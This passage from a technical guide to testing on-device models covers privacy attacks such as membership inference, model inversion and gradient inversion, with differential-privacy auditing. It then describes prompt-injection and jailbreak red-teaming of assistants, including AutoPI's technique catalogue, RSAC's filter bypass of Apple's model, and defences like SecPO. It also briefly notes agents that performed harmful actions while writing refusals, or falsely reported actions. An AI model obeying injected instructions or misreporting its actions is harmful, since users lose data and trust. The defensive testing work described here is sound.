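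Measuring such low rates takes many thousands of non-members, because with only 1,000, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to a single mistake. The members and non-members must also come from the same source. If all the non-members are newer articles, for example, an attack can succeed by recognising recent topics. Developers can avoid this by holding back a random part of their data before training.

### What an attacker gains from the weights

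An app may show its user only a label, but an attacker with a copy of the model also gets exact probabilities and the architecture, which they can use to build comparison models. With the weights, the attacker can also calculate the gradient of the loss on the suspected record, which tends to be small if the model has fitted that record.

Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, measured the advantage at a false positive rate of 1%. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Two attacks that used the weights identified 81% and 82% of members. The best attack that used only outputs identified 52%, and the other five identified less than 3%. The gap was much smaller for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, which they trained on different pictures. The best attack that used the weights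 identified 10% of its members, and the best that used only outputs identified 8%.

### Compressed models

Fu and colleagues found that quantizing a model to 8 bits does virtually nothing to hide traces of its training data, even though quantization discards detail. They conclude that 4-bit models are also largely as vulnerable as the originals, but their results at a false positive rate of 1% are more mixed. For ResNet-18, five of the six quantization methods reduced the best attack's detection rate from 82% to between 69% and 81%, and the sixth reduced it to 35%. For MobileNetV2, all six reduced it by between a quarter and a half.

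Below 4 bits, studies disagree about how much accuracy models lose in exchange for the extra privacy. At 2 bits, Fu and colleagues found that most models resisted the attacks, but some had stopped working. Two methods left ResNet-18 with an accuracy of about 1%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, got much better results with only three possible values per weight. On CIFAR-100, one method cut LiRA's detection rate at an FPR of 0.1% from 37.65% to 0.31%, while the model's accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 62.4%. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues quantized only the weights, whereas Fu and colleagues also quantized the numbers that pass between layers.

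The low detection rate may be partly due to how the attack was set up. Zhang and colleagues describe quantizing the target model but not the comparison models, and an attacker who quantized both might do better. Another method kept accuracy at 67.6%, but its leakage varied widely from one training run to the next, so testers can't rely on published averages for their own model.

Other forms of compression may increase the risk. Shang, Wang and colleagues found that repeatedly removing weights from a model makes it memorise more of its training data (*Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks*). Releasing several versions of a model can also help an attacker. Fu and colleagues note that *CompLeak* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combined the outputs of a full-precision model and its compressed version to infer whether particular data was used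 in training.

### Fine-tuned language models

Membership inference often fails on large language models that have had only their initial training, because that training goes through an enormous amount of text only a few times. Fine-tuning uses far less data and often repeats it, so it leaves clearer traces.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) detected these traces by comparing a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from. Their attack looks only at places where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. It adds up the increases in the correct token's log-probability after fine-tuning and divides them by the sum of the decreases. A high score suggests that the model trained on the passage. Correct guesses are less informative because the model already gave those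 tokens a high probability, which left training little room to raise it.

The attack needs only one run of each model and no comparison models. It does need token probabilities, which an attacker with the model file can calculate.

The team fine-tuned three models on 10,000 short news passages and tested them with another 10,000 they had held back. They either adjusted all the weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The table shows the share of members (passages used in training) identified at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, where random guessing would identify 1%.

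| Model | All weights adjusted | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA clearly leaked less here, but the team used the same learning rate for both methods and didn't compare how well the models learned the text. Some of the LoRA models may have leaked less because they hadn't learned the text as well.

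The team also tested Gemma-3-1B, which is small enough for a phone. After the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, the attack identified 1.8% of members among company emails, 4.6% among medical abstracts and 7.1% among German web pages, at a false positive rate of 1%. These detection rates are low, but an attacker can still correctly identify a few people.

### Recovering text and pictures

To extract training text, an attacker has the model generate a large amount of text and then uses membership inference to pick out passages that probably came from the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes this two-stage method. An attacker with the weights can generate text without limit and bypass any of the app's output filters. Developers can run a stricter test than outsiders, because they can search the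 training data for each generated passage and count exact matches.

Model inversion uses the same kind of calculation as creating an adversarial example. The attacker starts with a blank or random picture and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the score for one class. An attacker who has the weights can calculate that direction instead of estimating it from many queries. Carlini and colleagues note that inversion recovers general features of a class, not individual training examples, so the harm depends on the class. If a face-recognition model has one class per person, the picture may resemble that person, but a "dog" class would probably produce a blend of dogs.

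Guyomard and colleagues tried inversion on the nudity filter they had extracted from SafetyCore, but the optimisation "quickly collapsed". They suggest that the training pictures in each class were probably too varied for the attack to settle on a typical one, and that different classes may share features. Both explanations are plausible, but the team gives few details of the attempt, and a single failure is weak evidence that a more specialised method would fail too.

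### When the user's own data enters training

Most models on phones aren't trained on their users' data, so these attacks threaten only the people in the developer's original data. If a model is personalised, the attacks can also threaten the phone's owner. For example, a keyboard might train an adapter on the owner's messages.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that adapters make private text easier to recover because they concentrate what is new in the local data in a few megabytes. Ilić and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for membership inference, since LoRA leaked less than adjusting all the weights. But *Securing LLMs in the Wild* also makes a related point about small datasets, which is persuasive. In another test by Ilić and colleagues, leakage rose as the number of training passages fell from 250,000 to 10,000, and one person's messages could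 be a much smaller set.

An attacker who can read the adapter on someone's phone can often read the messages too. The adapter becomes a separate risk if the app copies it to a backup or keeps it after the owner deletes the messages. Testers can check for this by personalising the model on a phone with invented messages, deleting the messages and attacking the adapter that remains.

Federated learning trains one shared model on many people's phones. In the usual process, as Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe it, each phone trains the model locally and sends its new parameters to a server, which combines them and returns the result to all the phones. The original data stays on each phone, but the parameters sent to the server depend on it.

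An update can reveal the private data used to compute it. Suppose part of a model computes wx + b, where x is a private input and the model learns the weight w and the constant b. The gradient for w equals the gradient for b multiplied by x. If the phone sends gradients of 0.1 for w and 0.2 for b from a single record, anyone who sees them can divide 0.1 by 0.2 to find that x was 0.5. If the update combines many records, the same division gives only a blend of their inputs.

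For more complex models, the attacker starts with an invented input x*, calculates the gradient g(x*) that it would produce, and adjusts it to

minimise ‖g(x*) − g‖²

where g is the gradient the phone sent. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* argues that this search is faster with LoRA because the updates are small. But a smaller update also gives the attacker fewer numbers to match, so developers should test this on their own system. They should attack single updates, which the server or an eavesdropper might see, as well as the combined model that every participant receives.

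### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Developers usually apply it with DP-SGD. As *Detectability without Interference* (2026) explains, this algorithm clips each record's gradient to cap the record's influence, then adds random noise to the update. Smaller values of ε mean a stronger privacy guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail.

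*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) gives the resulting limit on any membership attack:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, δ close to 0 and an FPR of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members, even with access to the model's weights. With ε = 5 the limit rises to nearly 15%, and with ε = 8 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit at that FPR. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) expresses the guarantee as a limit on how certain an attacker can be. An attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data can become at most 73% sure if ε = 1 and at most 99.3% sure if ε = 5.

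The differential privacy guarantee may cover less than users expect. If it covers single messages with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and one person contributes ten messages, the guarantee for that person weakens to ε = 10. Developers of personalised or federated models should therefore state whether ε applies to a message or to a person. Quantizing a finished model during conversion can also weaken the guarantee, but only if the process uses private data. Some methods use sample records to adjust their rounding, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,024 training pictures.

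The noise also makes the model less accurate, and Zhang and colleagues consider the loss too great for many practical uses. Of the defences Fu and colleagues tested, differential privacy protected most consistently but reduced accuracy the most. They prefer dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

That preference rests on doubtful measures. The team measured accuracy on the training pictures, where any defence that prevents memorisation will score worse, even if the model handles new pictures just as well. They also judged protection by the attacks' average accuracy, which can be low even when a few people are exposed. Dropout offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and Carlini and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that lacked one.

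### Auditing the guarantee

A mistake in the training code can invalidate the guarantee without any visible effect on the model. Testers can look for such mistakes by running a membership attack and turning the limit around. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a set of auditing tools, uses

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 with δ close to 0. An attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members correctly identifies 200 members and wrongly labels 10 non-members as members. The true positive rate (TPR) is 2% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.1%, so ε appears to be at least ln 20, or about 3. To allow for chance, the tester recalculates this bound using the low end of a 95% confidence interval for the TPR (1.7%) and the high end for the FPR (0.18%). The bound is still about 2.2, so the claim is almost certainly false if the guesses are independent.

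They usually aren't independent when all the records went into the same model. Repeating the training solves this problem, but *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) notes that an audit can then require hundreds or thousands of training runs. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes a method introduced by Steinke and colleagues that needs only one run. Testers prepare special records called canaries, choose at random which ones to include in the training data, and then try to guess which were used to train the model. A statistical formula designed for this situation converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

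An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm it, because a low bound may only mean the attack was weak. In some of the tests in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing*, a stronger membership attack tripled the bound. Having too few canaries also limits the bound. With 100 canaries, even guessing every one correctly shows only that ε is at least about 3.5 (at 95% confidence, with δ = 0). The canaries have to be in the data before training starts, so developers need to plan the audit before the final training run.

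## Testing on-device language models and assistants

Fooling a message filter produces a wrong label, but fooling an assistant can also start an action, such as sending an email or changing a calendar entry, because the assistant can act on the free text its language model writes. Testers therefore have to check what the assistant does as well as what it writes.

An assistant joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request and any material the task needs, such as an email, into one sequence of tokens, which the model processes with the same weights. Training teaches the model to give the developer's and user's words priority over the email's, but nothing in the calculation enforces that priority. An attacker can therefore change what the model does by putting an instruction in the email.

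Testers look for three kinds of failure:

- In direct misuse, the user is the attacker and tries to get content that the developer has forbidden. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak. A low jailbreak rate in the app says little about a copied model, which runs without the app's filters.
- In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document and waits for the assistant to read it.
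- In system-prompt disclosure, the attacker gets the model to repeat the developer's instructions. An on-device app passes these instructions to the model locally, so an owner who can monitor the app's memory may not need to ask the model for them. Developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of them.

### An automated test loop

Testers can write attacks by hand, but many now automate the work:

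1. An attacker model writes an attack for a stated goal, such as getting the assistant to forward a private email.
2. The target assistant runs in a sandbox, a contained environment with invented data.
3. A judge, which may be a program or another language model, scores the result.
4. The attacker model uses the result to write its next attempt.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) builds such a loop around a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes. The techniques include faking the source of the text, disguising its wording, claiming authority and setting up a fictional scene. In each test scenario, the attacker model writes one short injection for every entry in the catalogue. When an injection fails, a judge model reads the record of the run and picks a reason from a fixed list, such as that the agent treated the text as data. The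 attacker model then writes up to three variants. Including one standard opening attack, each scenario involves at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts.

AutoPI uses its judge model only to diagnose failures. The benchmark's checker determines whether an attack succeeded, for instance by testing whether the agent sent the attacker's link.

The loop's purpose is to find many different weaknesses, so the team reports a second score alongside the attack success rate:

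technique coverage = techniques with at least one success ÷ all techniques in the catalogue

The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target model. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill are rival attackers that train or prepare before the test.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) |
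|---|---|---|
| One fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, whole catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, refining one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |

The success rates compare attack methods under the same limit on computation, but the technique counts include longer runs for the two rival methods. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority. Hardening a model against those attacks alone might leave it exposed to other techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which adding attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%. They haven't trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it isn't known whether the wider range of attacks would make a model more resistant.

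Part of AutoPI's lead in coverage comes from how coverage is measured, since its attacker model works through the same catalogue of techniques that the team uses for counting. To check for this, the team had another model label every successful attack, with the tool that produced it hidden. They also compared the tools at 98 successes each, where AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than in the table.

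The paper's other headline figures are based on very few successes. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a cloud model, AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than those of its three rivals. It succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, compared with 5 for each of two rivals, and in 6 of 57 scenarios, compared with 4 for the third. A difference of one or two scenarios could easily be due to chance.

A broad search can also underestimate how much damage a single technique can do. Damianakis and Psounis report a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one way of faking the text's source. Testers should repeat the search within each technique that shows promise.

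Damianakis and Psounis consider their setup generous to the attacker, who knows the user's request in advance and gets hundreds of tries. Each failed try on a cloud service risks detection, but hundreds of private tries are realistic with an on-device model. Assuming the attacker knows the exact request is still generous, although "summarise my new emails" would be a good guess.

### Simulated apps and real ones

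The second step of the loop needs an environment where an agent can delete files or send money without harming anyone. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 50 such environments, which imitate services like Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Testers can set each one to a chosen state, run an attack and reset it. The judges inspect the state after the attack, for example to see whether a payment went through.

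The platform's benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks. Agents built with Google's toolkit were the most vulnerable to indirect attacks, which succeeded against them 55.7% of the time. Even Claude Code, the most robust agent, had an overall attack success rate above 25%. These agents used large cloud models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the rates don't predict how a phone's model would do. The team also developed the attacks against a stand-in agent and kept effective ones, so the rates are for selected, strong attacks.

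Agents were significantly more vulnerable in messaging, email and calendar apps than in financial apps, where they often ignored even obvious injections. This difference is useful to someone testing a phone assistant that mainly reads messages and arranges meetings, because it works mostly in the more vulnerable apps.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GreyZone* that simulated services may leave out permission checks and other steps that determine whether an attack works. They instead used ten independently developed open-source applications, including an email assistant and a smart-home controller, and simulated only some outside services. Both approaches suit on-device testing. Testers can use simulations to try thousands of attacks with few resources, then confirm the successful ones on the real app.

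GreyZone tests the attack tools rather than the agents. Four automated red-teaming services each attempted 46 attacks three times. Three of the services each succeeded in 35 of their 138 runs (25.4%), and the fourth succeeded in 29 (21.0%). Across all four services, 18 of the 46 attacks succeeded at least once. None succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving a banking assistant, a smart home or a tool for managing servers.

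Those 14 failures don't show that the three applications are secure. In scenarios where the attack had to be placed in a document or web page, each run allowed only one injection, with no chance to revise it. An attacker with their own copy of an on-device assistant could keep revising the injection.

### What counts as success

One of GreyZone's banking runs shows why testers need to define exactly what counts as a successful attack. The attack tool put an instruction in an invoice, and the assistant chose the attacker as the payee. The assistant then asked the user to confirm the payment, and the test ended there. Zhou and colleagues count this as a failed attack because no money moved. That is right for a test of the whole application, but the model had followed the attacker's instruction. A developer who recorded only "failed" would miss that the confirmation step was the only thing protecting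 the user.

GreyZone counts any positive score as a success, even when a run disclosed only one of several protected items. Three services tied at 35 successes, but only 29 earned full marks for one service, 27 for another and 25 for the third. If only full marks counted, their success rates would have ranged from 18% to 21%.

A judge that reads only the assistant's reply can mistake a failed attack for a successful one, or a successful attack for a failed one. An assistant may write that it has sent a file when it hasn't. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently did the opposite, carrying out a harmful action and then writing a refusal. GreyZone's checkers look for evidence of the harm itself, such as a protected value in an outgoing email, and keep the attack tool's own verdict separate.

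Some goals, such as getting harmful advice, leave no trace that a program can check, so testers have to rely on a model's judgement. They can estimate the effect of its mistakes. Let c be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and w the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

reported rate = c × true rate + w × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an attack truly works 2% of the time, c is 90% and w is 5%. The reported rate is 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7%, more than three times the true one. Testers can estimate c and w by having people label a sample of the results, then reverse the formula:

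true rate = (reported rate − w) ÷ (c − w)

The correction matters most for well-defended models, where false alarms can outnumber real successes. It assumes that the judge errs at the same rate on new attacks as on the sample, so testers should label a fresh sample whenever the attack method changes.

### Finding where the injection got in

A developer can't tell from a successful attack alone which part of the assistant to fix. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting with injections already planted in an agent's data. Its tool acts as an ordinary user and asks questions that should lead the agent to the planted text. It tries to identify both the source, such as a mailbox, and the function that brought the text in, such as a search or a request for unread messages. The source alone isn't enough because two functions may read the same mailbox, and only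 one may let an injection through.

The tool first lists the agent's functions and writes separate questions for each risky source. It puts them to the agent, examines the record of what the agent retrieved and did, and revises them. When it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that route so the search moves on to others.

The team scored the tool on recall (the share of compromised sources it found) and precision (the share of sources it flagged that were compromised). In one test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, recall rose from 25.5% with an unguided red-teaming agent to 83.4% with PI-Hunter, and precision rose from 55.8% to 79.6%. Much of the benefit comes from writing separate questions for each source. In another test, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall was 48.0% with separate questions and 19.2% with general ones.

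Results were weaker when the agent had a defence. With a filter called PIGuard, the tool found 29.6% of compromised sources on AgentDojo. He and colleagues take the sources it did find as evidence that defences miss many injections, which seems fair. The low recall is harder to interpret, because the filter may have stopped some injections before the agent could reveal them, and the tool may have missed others. A developer can tell these cases apart by checking the filter's log.

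He and colleagues haven't tested the tool on live systems, but the method should suit a phone assistant because the developer knows every function the assistant can call. A tester could plant a harmless, marked instruction in each of an email, a calendar invitation and a web page, then check which of them changed the assistant's behaviour.

### Two tests of Apple's language model

Since 2025 Apple has let other companies' apps use its on-device language model, which has around 3 billion parameters. Filters check its input and output. CyCraft's *A First Look* compares the model with others of roughly similar size. CyCraft sells AI-based security products, so it gains from interest in AI risks, though its findings were largely favourable to Apple.

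CyCraft ran the tests in June 2025 on a laptop with an early beta of macOS 26. The tests used 196 prompt injections, 2,280 jailbreak prompts and 300 attempts to extract the system prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses to the first two groups. Higher scores mean better resistance.

| Model | Injections resisted | Jailbreak score | Extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 70.4% | 99.5% | 75.9% |
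| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% | not given | 58.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.5% | 95.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 92.9% | 44.1% |

On injections, Apple leads the second and third models by about two prompts out of 196. In these tests the user tried to override the system prompt, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models resist instructions hidden in mail or web pages.

The jailbreak score measures Apple's model and filter together, because CyCraft gave full marks whenever the filter blocked a request. CyCraft mentions no comparable filter on the rival models and gives no figure for harmless requests blocked by mistake. The extraction score measures how much of the system prompt's wording appears in the reply, so a model that revealed its instructions in different words could still score well.

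CyCraft then used an attacker model to revise 50 harmful requests in response to the answers Apple's model gave. Reviewers judged that 13 (26%) produced technical detail that might help an attacker, and that another five were doubtful. The contrast with 99.5% shows how much a fixed list of prompts can miss. But the revised requests had drifted towards academic and professional questions, and some no longer clearly asked for anything harmful. CyCraft didn't run this test on the rival models, so the results can't be used to compare them with Apple's.

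In *Rotten Apples*, the research lab of RSAC, the company behind the security conference of the same name, tested indirect injection. The researchers combined text that makes the model abandon its task with a way to disguise the forbidden output from both filters. They placed the attack among ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs and paired it with tasks such as correcting spelling. In 76 of 100 trials, the attack succeeded in making the model produce the offensive text they had chosen.

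RSAC's 76% is much higher than the roughly 30% of injections that got past Apple's model in CyCraft's test. The two studies used different software versions and success criteria, but the difference in attacks probably explains much of the gap. CyCraft used a fixed collection of prompts, while RSAC designed its attack to defeat Apple's model and its filters.

RSAC called the model directly through the operating system instead of attacking a finished app. The test showed that an attacker could control the model's output, but not that anyone's data would leak. The damage would depend on what data and functions an app gives the model. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reports the lab's estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million users had installed apps that might be vulnerable. The researchers had seen no malicious use.

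RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. RSAC gives no success rate for the updated systems, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Websites and Chrome's local model

Chrome can run Gemini Nano, a small Google model, on desktop computers, and websites can send it requests through the Prompt API. In November 2026 TrendAI, which sells security for AI systems, criticised this arrangement in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*. TrendAI says that Chrome installs a 4.27 GB model on qualifying computers without asking, and that any HTTPS website the user visits can then run it with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit.

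Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) supports much of this. It describes no consent prompt or rate limit, but it does require a website to check for user activation, such as a click, before starting the model download. Embedded content from another site can't use the model unless the host page allows it. Mozilla's *Prompt API* adds that a site can start a session with the model only if the user has recently interacted with the page. These rules don't resolve TrendAI's complaint about consent, because a user can click on a page without agreeing to let it run a model.

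According to Google's documentation, last updated in September 2025, Chrome downloads the model when a site first uses it. But some users complained in spring 2026 that Chrome had started downloading a multi-gigabyte file automatically, as Kerns reported in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). Users can turn the feature off in Chrome's settings. Lucas (2026) found in *Living off the Local Model* that software already running on the computer can get past the click requirement by simulating a click or bypassing the check. Opera's preview of a similar feature instead uses permissions for each site, according to Vargas (2026) in *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop*.

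A website with access to the model supplies the text and receives the answer. This access doesn't by itself let the site read the user's email, and its direct effect on the user is mostly to use processor time and battery. Prompt injection becomes a risk when a trusted site or browser extension gives the model text that someone else wrote. One of Google's suggested uses is an extension that finds event details on web pages and creates calendar entries from them. A tester should try that extension on pages with planted instructions and check what it adds to the calendar.

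### Are small or compressed models easier to attack?

Models that run on phones and laptops are small and often heavily quantized. Mint Security, a security firm, lists the two original versions of Gemini Nano at 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, both quantized to 4 bits. A small model may be worse at distinguishing instructions from data, and quantization may weaken its safety training.

The tests described here offer only indirect evidence about how a model's size affects its robustness. In CyCraft's comparison, Llama-3.2-3B resisted 55.1% of injections and Qwen3-4B resisted 69.5%, though they are close in size. In the AutoPI study, attackers broke between 43% and 84% of scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B, while the same attackers broke at most 6.2% with Claude Haiku 5.5. But these two models come from different companies and were trained differently. Damianakis and Psounis, drawing on an earlier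 study, consider a model's family more important to its robustness than its raw capability.

The quantization attack by Egashira and colleagues doesn't show that ordinary quantization makes a model less safe, because it relied on a model prepared to misbehave once quantized.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size or precision. A developer could do so by testing several sizes from one model family, and one model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with the same attacks and the filters switched off. The test needs more prompts than CyCraft used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in resistance from 70% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

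(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,400

prompts for each version, or usually fewer if both versions receive the same ones. The tester should also measure how well each version does ordinary tasks. A badly compressed model may resist an injection only because it can no longer carry out complicated instructions, including the user's.

### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

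Damianakis and Psounis describe a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but will probably never eliminate it. The main argument is that models still fail to separate instructions from data, and an attacker can always try new wording. This view is supported by a study they cite of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

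Others think careful design can rule out the attack. He et al. describe a defence called MELON as having theoretical guarantees under certain assumptions. In the study of twelve defences, however, adaptive attacks on MELON succeeded at least 95% of the time, so those assumptions evidently don't cover every realistic attacker. A system called CaMeL has a stronger claim to ruling out the attack, because it plans its actions from the user's request alone, so text in an email can't add new ones. Damianakis and Psounis accept that such designs resist injected text by construction, and that they can't be tested by rewording an attack.

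The disagreement partly depends on what "eliminate" means. CaMeL's approach can stop an email containing injected instructions from making the assistant send a file the user never mentioned. It can't guarantee an accurate summary of that email, because the model still has to read the attacker's text to summarise it. RSAC's attack caused harm through the model's output text, without calling any function. For assistants that read other people's writing, it is therefore safer to assume that injection can be contained but not eliminated.

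Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell Chrome's developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. Testers can apply the same rule by replacing the assistant's model with a simple program that always does what the attacker wants. They then record which messages the app sends, which files it opens and which actions it blocks until the user confirms them.

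## Strengthening the model and its input handling

Developers can turn a successful attack into training material by pairing it with the right answer. For example, they can label a promotional text full of zero-width spaces as promotional, or pair an email containing a planted instruction with a summary that ignores the instruction. They should set some attacks aside for testing before training begins. A model usually does well on the attacks it trained on, so only unfamiliar ones can show whether it has become harder to fool.

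### Adversarial training

A fixed collection of adversarial pictures soon goes out of date, because training changes the weights and different pictures then fool the model. Adversarial training avoids this by creating new attacks throughout training. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

E is the average over the training examples, and the part in square brackets is the attacker's usual search for the most damaging δ. Training therefore lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture instead of on the original.

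One training step works like this:

1. The software takes a batch of pictures with their correct labels.
2. It holds the weights fixed and runs K steps of PGD on each picture.
3. It calculates the loss on the altered pictures, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly, discards the altered pictures and takes the next batch.

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as an ordinary training step. With K attack steps per weight update, adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as many passes as ordinary training. At K = 10, an 8-hour training run would take about 88 hours. The extra computation happens on the developer's computers during training, so the finished model runs as fast on the phone as before.

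Adversarial training may still make a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Suppose a faint texture makes each colour value two steps higher, on average, in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs. An ordinary model can use that texture to classify more pictures correctly. But an attacker who can change each value by up to eight steps can erase the texture and add its opposite, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore it.

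### How much accuracy robustness costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained image models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack, in this case AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. For each set of pictures, the table shows the most robust model, then the average loss across all the models tested. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

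| Pictures | Budget ε | Clean accuracy of best model | Robust accuracy of best model | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The losses are relative to ordinary models of the same or a similar design. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The true loss may be larger, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models trained on extra data, which probably raised their clean accuracy. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

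The networks with the highest robust accuracy are large, and small ones do worse. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports 82.6% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the much smaller PreActResNet-18. Training with a rival method against stronger attacks, by raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 10/255, increased robust accuracy only from 50.7% to 50.9% and reduced clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%.

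Trading accuracy for robustness makes sense only for models that people have a reason to attack, such as a nudity filter or a face check, because every user notices the lost accuracy.

### Keeping robustness in a compressed model

Converting a model to run on a phone can undo some of this hardening. *Recti-Q* (2026) cites earlier studies in which quantization made models more vulnerable to attack. It adds that methods for preserving robustness often need the full training data and compute-intensive retraining.

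Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found no such harm in small models that interpret brain signals. Under PGD, one network's accuracy stayed between 22% and 24% at full precision, with half its weights removed, and after two kinds of 8-bit quantization. They attacked simulated quantized models, which have usable gradients, and then checked that a real 8-bit version gave the same predictions 95% to 98% of the time. But this network had little robustness to lose, so the result doesn't show that an adversarially trained model would keep its advantage after compression.

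Developers can also prepare for compression during training. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes CACTUS, a method that trains a model to withstand both input changes and compression. In the paper's experiments, compressed models kept the accuracy and provable robustness of uncompressed ones. Whichever method developers use, they need to measure robust accuracy again on the release build.

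### Training language models on collected attacks

To harden a language model, developers collect the prompts that succeeded in attacking it. They train it against direct misuse by pairing each harmful request with a refusal. Refusing is the wrong response to an indirect injection, because a user who asked for a summary of an email still wants one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent completes the user's task under attack, and how often it completes the task when there is no attack. An assistant that refused everything would block every attack but never complete the user's task.

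Meta-SecAlign, a well-known defence, trains a model on pairs of responses to a text that contains a planted instruction. The good response does what the user asked, and the bad one obeys the planted instruction. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attack raised that rate to 96% in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the twelve-defence study that Damianakis and Psounis cite.

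Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trace the failure to two causes, the training loss and the weak attacks in the training data. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β(g − r))

Here σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. g is the good response's log-probability minus the bad one's in the model under training, with the injection present. r is the same difference in a frozen copy of the original model. Meta-SecAlign calculates r with the injection present. The original model tends to obey injections, so r is low and the model under training looks good by comparison. SecPO calculates r with the injection removed, when the original model behaves as it should.

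Suppose r is −5 with the injection and 20 without it, β is 0.1, and the model being trained has no preference yet, so g = 0. The example pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to σ(β(r − g)), which is 0.38 for Meta-SecAlign and 0.88 for SecPO. SecPO therefore pushes hardest on the examples where the injection changed the original model's behaviour most.

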